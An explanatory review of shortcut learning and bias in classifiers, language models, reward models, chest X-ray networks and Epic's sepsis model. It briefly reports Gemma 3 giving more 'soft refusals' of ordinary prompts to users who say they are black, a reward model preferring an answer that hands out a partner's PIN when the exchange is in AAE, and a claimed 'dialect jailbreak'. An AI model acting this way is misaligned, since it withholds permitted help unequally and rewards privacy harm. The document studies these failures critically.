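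Suppose a harmless expression appears equally often in AAE tweets and other tweets, and annotators mark it as offensive in 60% of the AAE tweets but only 20% of the others. A classifier that can detect the dialect matches the most labels, 70%, by flagging the expression only in AAE tweets. Across both groups, annotators mark the expression as offensive 40% of the time, so a classifier that can't detect the dialect matches the most labels, 60%, by never flagging it. This second classifier is right about every tweet, but its accuracy is ten points lower because accuracy is usually measured against the annotators' labels.

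If the rates were instead 90% and 30%, the average would be 60%, and a classifier that could not detect the dialect would flag the expression in everyone's tweets. That would make other writers worse off without helping AAE writers. Something similar could have happened with the Davidson data, where nearly all the AAE tweets were labelled as toxic.

Some methods filter the training data by discarding examples that a simple model finds easy, on the theory that a shortcut is enough to classify them. If annotators mislabelled many harmless AAE tweets, the remaining examples can also contain those errors. Zhou and colleagues tested filtering and other debiasing methods on toxic language detection and found that they had only limited success in preventing bias linked to swearwords, identity terms or AAE.

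"Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection" concludes that relabelling the data works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. The researchers used a language model to translate tweets in African American English (AAE) into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too, which weakened the association between AAE and toxicity. They present this only as a proof of concept because the new labels came from machines. A translation that softened an insult could turn a correct label into a wrong one, and the classifier had biases of its own. Labels from people who know AAE would be more reliable, but slower and more expensive to collect.

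### Toxicity judgements by newer models

In Ghimire's test of toxic-bert, 10,000 AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for 10,000 tweets in standard English. But the median for the AAE tweets was about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the difference. The gap in "identity hate" scores was proportionally larger, but both averages were low (0.046 and 0.005).

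Ghimire says that toxic-bert penalises people for saying the same thing in a different dialect, but the tweets were not matched versions of the same message. Differences in swearing, topic or actual hostility could explain some of the gap, and Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless. The study includes one matched pair for religion. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90. A website with a cut-off of 0.70 would flag only the second sentence. This pair clearly illustrates the paired-text method, but one pair can't show how common such differences are.

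*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes a larger paired test. The researchers wrote 20 messages and 15 personal introductions in both standard English and AAE, then asked 19 language models to annotate them. The models annotated the messages for toxicity and anger, among other things. They gave 144,402 answers, but the main statistical test averages the answers for each text, so each pair counts once. This is the right choice because asking a model about the same sentence many times reveals little about how it treats other sentences, but it means that the toxicity results rest on only 20 pairs.

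### Other unequal treatment of AAE

Language models can also treat AAE writers differently without classifying their text as toxic. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 released models, including GPT-4, texts in AAE and standard English without mentioning race. They inserted each text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They call this matched guise probing, after a method in which people judge recordings of the same speaker using different languages or dialects.

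The models associated AAE with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. These percentages combine pairs of texts matched in content with texts that differed in content, but the researchers report that both kinds gave broadly consistent results.

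When the researchers named the race instead, the models' associations were much more positive. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, described African Americans more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 (an average of 1.05 compared with 0.22, on a scale from −2 to 2). Its associations with AAE were about as negative as GPT-3's (−1.03 and −1.15). So training that reduces bias when a group is named may have little effect when only the dialect indicates the group. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

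Part of the problem may lie in the reward models used for this kind of training. A reward model scores possible answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 released reward models on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. When the questions and answers were machine-translated into AAE, accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model preferred a refusal when the user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when the exchange was in AAE. These errors are failures to judge answers correctly, which is a different problem from treating AAE as abusive.

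Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in dialect. They gave two open models about 2,200 prompts on topics such as politics and religion. Only Gemma 3 failed to comply with any of them. Most of these failures were "soft refusals", in which it avoided the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. There were 630 when the user claimed to be a black man, 116 when the request was in AAE, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity.

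Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that AAE helps users get past the model's safeguards. The counts don't support that reading well, because AAE produced slightly more soft refusals than the plain request. Users who claimed to be white or Singaporean also received 848 soft refusals between them, so adding a personal introduction seems to have caused much of the effect, whatever identity it gave. There is stronger evidence that the model treated users who said they were black worse than users who said they were white. After adjusting for differences between the prompts, the researchers found that stating a black identity raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

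### When the rewritten text is not equivalent

All of these comparisons depend on the quality of the rewriting. In the swearword study, Harris and colleagues checked 50 of their reworded tweets and found that 78% contained no swearwords and kept their original meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that replacing swearwords reduces toxic classifications, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which replacements they used. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

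Rewriting text into a dialect is harder. The researchers in the refusal study used the same AAE request for every prompt, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". They drafted it with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic guidelines, but did not have native speakers write it. A model's reaction to one artificial sentence may be weak evidence of how it treats people who write in AAE.

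In the reward-model study by Mire and colleagues, the results differed with how the paired texts were produced. When the AAE versions were machine-translated, all 17 models preferred standard English, usually by a wide margin. The study also tested 2,365 pairs in which the AAE text came from real tweets and speech and people had written the standard versions. On those pairs, six models significantly preferred standard English, nine significantly preferred AAE, and two showed no clear preference. The translation rules may have produced odd text that the models disliked for reasons unrelated to AAE. In an earlier evaluation, AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated one of the two translation tools 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. But the human-written texts were mostly social-media posts with no question attached, which reward models aren't built to score.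 The comparison therefore can't show whether the translations exaggerated the bias or the unusual format hid it.

To check whether an effect is specific to African American English, researchers can include text that is equally unusual but not in that dialect, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of an X-ray as a control. Hofmann and colleagues did this with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text. A general bias against dialects or non-standard text was not enough to explain their results.

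*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts instead from real AAE. The researchers used a language model to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English and then back into AAE, and had six open models label the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral. Their main measure excludes tweets whose original and back-translated AAE versions received different labels from a model, because the translation may have changed the meaning. They also kept only tweets whose back-translated version sounded natural to native speakers.

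Gemma 3 gave the AAE and standard versions different labels in 15.1% of cases before these exclusions and 13.4% after, a difference within the margin of error. Detectable translation errors therefore explain little of this model's inconsistency. However, a translation that softened a tweet's tone could still pass the check if translating it back into AAE restored the tone. The figures also concern sentiment rather than toxicity, and they don't show which dialect received the more negative labels.

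In a separate test, all six models were more likely to continue AAE text in standard English than in AAE, and double negatives were among the features that most strongly triggered this switch. Harris and colleagues found no clear effect of such grammar on toxicity labels, although few of the tweets they studied contained it. Grammar may therefore affect the text a model generates more than it affects whether the model flags text as toxic.

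The size of the effect also depends on how researchers ask the question. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matched tweets, seeing either one tweet at a time or both versions together. Bias was greater when the models saw both. A moderation system normally scores each message by itself, so ratings of single tweets better indicate how it would treat a user.

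## Race, age and sex in medical scans: what a model can read and what it uses

Researchers can rewrite a message in another dialect, but they can't easily change the patient's race or age in an X-ray without changing anything else in the image. Much of the research on these traits therefore starts by testing whether a network can detect them in a scan, and often it can. A diagnostic model could then use them as a shortcut, but it may also encode a patient's race without using it to make the diagnosis.

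### Race in X-rays and CT scans

Radiologists have generally assumed that a scan doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone. The table shows the AUCs.

| Scans | Same source as training data | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
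| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | Not tested |

The chest networks still worked at hospitals that had supplied no training images, so local markers or scanner settings can't be the whole explanation. To check whether the networks were detecting something more obvious that differs between racial groups, the researchers tried to predict race from other patient information, without the image.

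| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the image does. The networks also did well on patients with no recorded disease, and on X-rays whose brightest parts the researchers had clipped to remove information about bone density. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Some networks kept their accuracy on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The researchers never found out what the networks were detecting.

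A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which makes it harder to dismiss disease as part of the explanation. That AUC is still far above chance, though, and balancing the data may have left fewer images to train on.

Models can predict race more accurately from some kinds of scan than from others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks trained on heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large datasets.

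Gichoya and colleagues worry that a model could use race to make worse diagnoses for Black patients, and that radiologists would not notice because they can't see race in the image. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments don't show this happening. They acknowledge that they found no new racial disparities, yet write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes. They infer this from their own result and earlier reports of unequal performance, but no experiment in the study connects the two.

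### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

A network can also predict things that no doctor would look for in a scan. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays. The networks learned to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

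These scores are modest but too high to be luck. The networks had found real correlations in the data, but these did not come from any effect of beans on the knee. Possible cues include the make of the X-ray machine and where the patient was scanned, since diets differ between regions. Age and sex could also have helped, because they affect both what people drink and how their bones look. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks relied on others, and Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as only marginally successful. The same networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

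A nonsense target is useful because nobody will mistake the result for a medical discovery. If a network had predicted future heart disease from knee X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, researchers might have looked for a new warning sign in the joint. The study shows that an above-chance score alone does not justify that search.

Hill and colleagues' study doesn't show that diagnostic models for knees use any of these cues. As they note, a network's ability to learn a variable shows only that a shortcut is possible.

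### Reading race from a network that never learned it

In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the race study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze all but its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had implicitly learned to recognise race while learning to detect disease.

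In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) ran the same test on four networks, using Stanford's CheXpert images. The table shows how well a new final layer could identify each racial group.

| What the network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
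| Disease, from white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained only on photographs did as well as the disease networks. Even random weights preserved some information about race. So a high score on this test doesn't show that a network learned to identify race in order to diagnose disease.

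For example, suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, x and y, and its disease score is x + y. Suppose x − y is positive for one racial group and negative for another. Patients with values (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4, but x − y is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. A new final layer could identify race perfectly from these features, even though race has no effect on the disease score.

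Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs that race affected the diagnosis. They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together, and its accuracy for disease hardly changed. Inside this network, disease and race varied along largely separate directions, as in the example. This is only limited evidence against a shortcut, because a network that already used race might gain nothing from being explicitly trained to predict it, and inspecting features by eye can miss weak effects. The scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) did shift for Black patients.

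### Training on skewed data

A more direct way to test whether networks will use a trait is to make the trait predict the diagnosis in the training data but not in the test data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, with 1,296 patients who had acute respiratory failure. They first checked which traits a network could detect. The AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity, 0.72 for being 63 or older and 0.66 for race. The AUC for race was lower than Gichoya and colleagues found, but only 9% of these patients were Black, and the confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.79.

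The researchers then trained networks to detect heart failure on data in which the diagnosis and one trait always went together. They tested the networks on 111 patients, among whom the diagnosis was unrelated to any of the traits. For comparison, they trained other networks on a similar amount of data without the skew. They repeated the experiment with pneumonia on two large public collections, using 1,000 test patients. The table shows the results for sex.

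| Images | Diagnosis | AUC, unskewed training | AUC, training skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Skewing the data by age, obesity, race, insurance or marital status also reduced performance. Skewing it by whether patients had a pacemaker did not, although few had one.

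This is good evidence that networks will rely on a patient's sex if doing so improves their accuracy in training. But every patient with heart failure in the training data was of one sex and every patient without it was of the other, so the labels gave the network no way to separate heart failure from sex. Ordinary datasets contain many exceptions, and the drops in the table therefore show what can happen in an extreme case.

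As a remedy, the researchers trained the network in stages, first on the two public collections and then to detect pneumonia in their own patients, where the diagnosis was not tied to the trait. Finally, they froze all but the last layer and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. With data skewed by age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92).

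Some of this gain may come from the additional X-rays, but the method also beat versions that used the public collections without the pneumonia stage. The frozen network probably still carried some information about age, since even random features retain much information about sex and race. The last layer has only about a thousand weights, which may have limited how well it could use that information. The method also needs unskewed data for a related diagnosis, which a hospital may not have.

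### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

In real data, a trait may be partly a shortcut and partly a genuine risk factor. Brown and colleagues, whose acne example appeared earlier, designed their shortcut test for this situation. They add a second output to a diagnostic model to predict the patient's age. By strengthening or reversing this output's influence on the shared features during training, they can make those features contain more or less information about age. They train the model five times at each of 25 settings, which gives 125 versions.

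For each version, they measure two things. The first is how well a new final layer can predict age from the frozen features. For one set of chest X-rays, the average error ranged from about 6.4 years for a network trained only on age to 13.6 years for always guessing the mean. The second is how much the model's error rates change with age. They summarise this as a number s, where the change in performance over ten years is roughly:

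change per decade = e^(10 × s) − 1

A value of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade, and 0.02 means about 22%. If versions of the model with less age information are consistently fairer, the model has probably been using age as a shortcut.

The researchers checked the test on pleural effusion by removing some training images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease. In the table, a negative correlation means that versions of the model with larger errors in predicting age were fairer.

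| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.116 | 0.22 |

Among models that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average performance difference of 1.6% per decade, compared with 47% for those trained on skewed data. A hospital could not have told the two kinds of model apart by measuring how much age information they contained.

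The test also found a shortcut involving race. In models that detect an enlarged heart on Stanford X-rays, versions that encoded race more strongly treated Black and white patients less equally (correlation 0.469, p below 0.001). Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate. The race-recognition study lacked this kind of evidence, though the result here covers only one diagnosis in one collection.

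Negative results from the test need more caution. For acne, the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), close to the −0.224 that Brown and colleagues counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The two results fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold, but that doesn't mean they are clearly different. The test also detects only whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm it does.

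### Who gets a false all-clear

The concern about race and sex in chest X-rays owes much to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 paper by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues. They trained research models on three public collections, separately and combined, totaling 707,626 images. They then examined the label "no finding", which means the model detected no disease. A false positive for this label is a sick patient classified as healthy.

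In the Boston data, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were often even higher for patients in two of these groups. In the NIH data, however, rates were highest among men and people over 80.

In the affected groups, the models also called healthy patients sick less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have increased both false alarms and missed diagnoses, so the models must be selectively underdiagnosing these patients.

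Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, reply that differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model wrongly clears 5% of patients with severe disease and 40% of those with mild disease, whatever their race or age. If 80% of the sick patients in group A have severe disease, the model misses 12% of them (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%). If only 40% of the sick patients in group B have severe disease, it misses 26%. This gap arises even though the model uses no information about the group.

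The groups in these collections do differ. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% from younger women. If a group's scores are generally closer to the healthy end, a single cut-off will miss more of its sick patients and raise fewer false alarms among its healthy ones, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

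The labels are also a problem, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 on a sample of the Stanford data. As with the tweets, a model that copies biased labels can look fair when the test labels share the bias. Interpreting the gaps as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are mostly right for every group. But the training labels came from the same source, so under that assumption they would be mostly right too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them.

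Glocker and colleagues tested the argument about patient mix. They set the cut-off so that 20% of all sick patients would wrongly get "no finding". For Black patients, the rate was about 3 percentage points higher than this in the Stanford data and 5 in the Boston data. They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rate. The gap disappeared in the Stanford data and shrank considerably in the Boston data.

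This supports the reply for "no finding", but after the same correction, the model was still worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients in the Stanford data. Differences in age and disease rates therefore explain only some of the published gaps. The others could come from mislabelled images, or from a shortcut based on race or something else. Chest drains, for example, explain much of the gap between men and women in pneumothorax models.

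Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy, but a patient sent home with an undetected disease is harmed whatever the cause. The problem persists in large models pretrained on images and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of around 20% in the rate of false all-clears between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in the Boston data. The reply by Bernhardt and colleagues applies here too, since the two groups are likely to have very different diseases.

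### Checking a dataset before training

Developers can check a dataset for bias before a model fails. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), the paper behind the tool, builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images.

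The tool scores each recorded attribute, such as age or scanner type, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the correct label. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both meets both conditions for a shortcut. Sex, for example, is highly detectable in chest X-rays but has no utility if men and women in the data have the disease equally often.

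In an image dataset, G-AUDIT ranked image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks. In a set of health records used to study stigmatising language, the doctor's specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An audit limited to race, age and sex would have missed these. But the tool can only rank recorded attributes, and its results only predict what a model might do, so developers still have to test the trained model.

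### Removing a trait from a model

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to stop a network from using a known cue. In their X-ray experiment, the task was to detect pleural effusion and the cue was the patient's sex. They chose the Stanford training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases.

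The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis until the two are no longer linked. Another was adversarial training, the approach that Xia and colleagues used against dialect bias. The other methods split the network's features into two parts, one for effusion and one for sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between them:

loss = average error on effusion and sex + λ × dependence between the two parts

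The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods measure dependence differently, for instance by distance correlation or mutual information, both of which are zero when the two parts are independent.

The table shows the AUC on test data where sex and effusion were unrelated, and on test data where their relationship was the reverse of the one in training. The last column shows how often a separate classifier could identify the patient's sex from the features used to detect effusion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

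| Method | AUC, unrelated | AUC, reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing and adversarial training left about the same amount of information about sex in the features, but their AUCs on the reversed test differed by 0.20. After rebalancing, sex was still readable, but the network relied on it much less. The more elaborate methods removed nearly all of the information about sex but were barely more accurate than rebalancing on this task. They helped more on eye scans to which the researchers had added an artificial cue, where distance correlation with rebalancing scored 0.98 on the reversed test, compared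 with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

All of these methods require a record of the cue for each training image, so they can't remove a cue that nobody has noticed. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, reduce the labelling needed by training a "teacher" network on a small, balanced set of images. A second network learns from the full dataset while also matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. In many of their experiments, this second network performed about as well as one trained on data without the shortcut. Somebody still has to know enough about the likely shortcuts to choose the teacher's images.

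### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

A correction can also stop working when a model is used at a different hospital. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* describes a test of five methods on models for four diseases, using the original dataset and data from five other hospitals. The methods could reduce the gaps between demographic groups on the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to the other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024).

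The earlier example with severe and mild disease shows one way this can happen. The model missed 12% of the sick patients in group A and 26% in group B. Suppose developers adjust it so that it misses half as many severe cases and half as many mild cases in group B. Its miss rate for group B falls to 13%, which nearly closes the gap. At a second hospital, 80% of the sick patients in both groups have severe disease. Without the adjustment, the model would have missed 12% of each group there. With it, the model misses 12% of group A and 6% of group B, so the adjustment has created a gap.

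A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's report that a model is fair. It has to measure the model's error rates on its own patients, just as it has to check the cut-offs.

### When age or sex is legitimate evidence

The workshop study also found that making models fairer sometimes worsened other aspects of their performance, and its researchers ask whether removing these shortcuts always helps. Removing shortcuts based on age or sex often does not. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignores such facts may make worse diagnoses.

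A model can be using age correctly when it gives different scores to two patients with the same X-ray finding. Suppose a disease affects 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The shadow then multiplies the odds of disease by four, which raises the probability from 5% to about 17% for a younger patient and from 20% to 50% for an older one.

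The scores are correct only where disease rates are similar to those in the example. They would be wrong at a clinic where the disease is equally common at all ages. Jabbour and colleagues say that a correlation that holds across populations, such as the higher risk of pneumonia in older adults, can be informative, while one produced by the way a hospital collected its data is spurious. By this standard, the link between sex and COVID-19 in the datasets of DeGrave and colleagues is a borderline case, because it held in both datasets but may not hold elsewhere.

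Even a valid correlation can lead a model to misjudge unusual patients. If the cut-off in the example were 30%, the model would flag the older patient and clear the younger one, although their X-rays look the same. Similarly, a model that uses sex could miss breast cancer in a man. Brown and colleagues also warn that a model may give age too much weight and visible signs of disease too little. They therefore count an effect as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its accuracy, and they let the model's users decide how much improvement is enough.

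Race is harder to justify as evidence. Gichoya and colleagues treat it as a social category. Brown and colleagues do too, and they consider any use of such a category in diagnosis likely to be a shortcut. But ignoring race may also be unfair, since Glocker and colleagues cite work in which a model needs information about group membership to treat the groups equally.

Whether a model should use age also depends on what its score is for. Age belongs in a score of the patient's overall risk, but it should be left out of a score meant to describe what the image shows, because the radiologist may otherwise count age twice, as in the hip-fracture simulation. Since a network can detect age without being given it, a hospital can't tell which kind of score it is getting just from knowing that the date of birth was left out of the input.

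## Systems in use: hospitals and social media platforms

Most of the models described so far were research models, and the tests of marketed products mostly used images or sentences that researchers had chosen. There is much less evidence about shortcuts in systems that people relied on. The best-documented hospital case is a program that uses patients' electronic records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Although it is not an imaging model, it is included here because its apparent shortcut is much like relying on a chest drain in an X-ray.

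### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model, a logistic regression, multiplies each item it takes from the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

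Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such case.

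According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. Epic also argued that the model would probably have caught those 183 patients in real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more patients, and it could not have improved the AUC.

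Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave a different explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh thought this definition was of little value to hospitals, though he did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong.

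### How a doctor's order becomes a cue

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (a sign of severe illness), antibiotics or fluids. These orders go into the electronic record, and the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A patient's score could therefore rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. If the patient later met the formal criteria, the score would count as a successful early warning even though the doctor had suspected sepsis first, a problem researchers call label leakage.

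*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for it using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one such order before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
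|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert carried almost no information before staff began to act. Counting only scores from before the blood culture order lowered the AUC to 0.53, the largest drop for any individual order. Doing the same for fluids lowered it to 0.61.

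Part of the drop also occurs because the record holds less information early in a stay. To account for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. About three fifths of the drop in Epic's model could therefore have occurred without reliance on orders.

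The method may also have made both models look worse than they were. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis had a median stay of 86 hours and so had more chances to receive one high score. This could help explain an AUC below 0.5, but not why Epic's model lost more performance than the comparison model.

This is the strongest evidence of a shortcut in a system in use, but it is indirect. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said only that her team suspected the data encoded clinicians' suspicions. A more direct test would delete the orders from a record, leave everything else unchanged and recalculate the score. In a logistic regression, the weight on antibiotics would show the effect immediately.

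As with chest drains, an ordinary external test could miss this shortcut, because doctors everywhere order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis.

### Whether the alerts helped patients

Neither Michigan study measured whether the model helped or harmed anyone. Epic responded to the second study by citing research in which hospitals using the model cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and gave antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

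The 44% figure is weak evidence. It comes from comparing one period before the alerts with one after, and the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out. Staff who look harder for sepsis will also record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient does better.

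The evidence that the model speeds up antibiotics is stronger, though mixed. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care, or to usual care with the model's alerts also sent to doctors and pharmacists. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the patients with alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. However, The Hospitalist reported that the model made little difference to the timing of antibiotics in a study of just over 200 patients in Louisiana.

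The MetroHealth result is compatible with the model relying on a shortcut. In the Michigan data, the first order was most often for lactate. An alert that follows a lactate test can still get antibiotics to the patient sooner, especially if it also reaches a pharmacist, so a model can be a useful reminder even if it detects nothing the doctor has missed.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the new version also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis.

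In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, did worse at every site. So the updated version seems to depend much less on clinicians' orders.

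Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test at a Boston health system, with the scores hidden from staff, and also concluded that performance did not drop significantly. The Sepsis-3 part of their test could hardly have found a drop, because they dated the onset of sepsis to the culture or antibiotics, so almost no scores fell between the orders for these and the onset.

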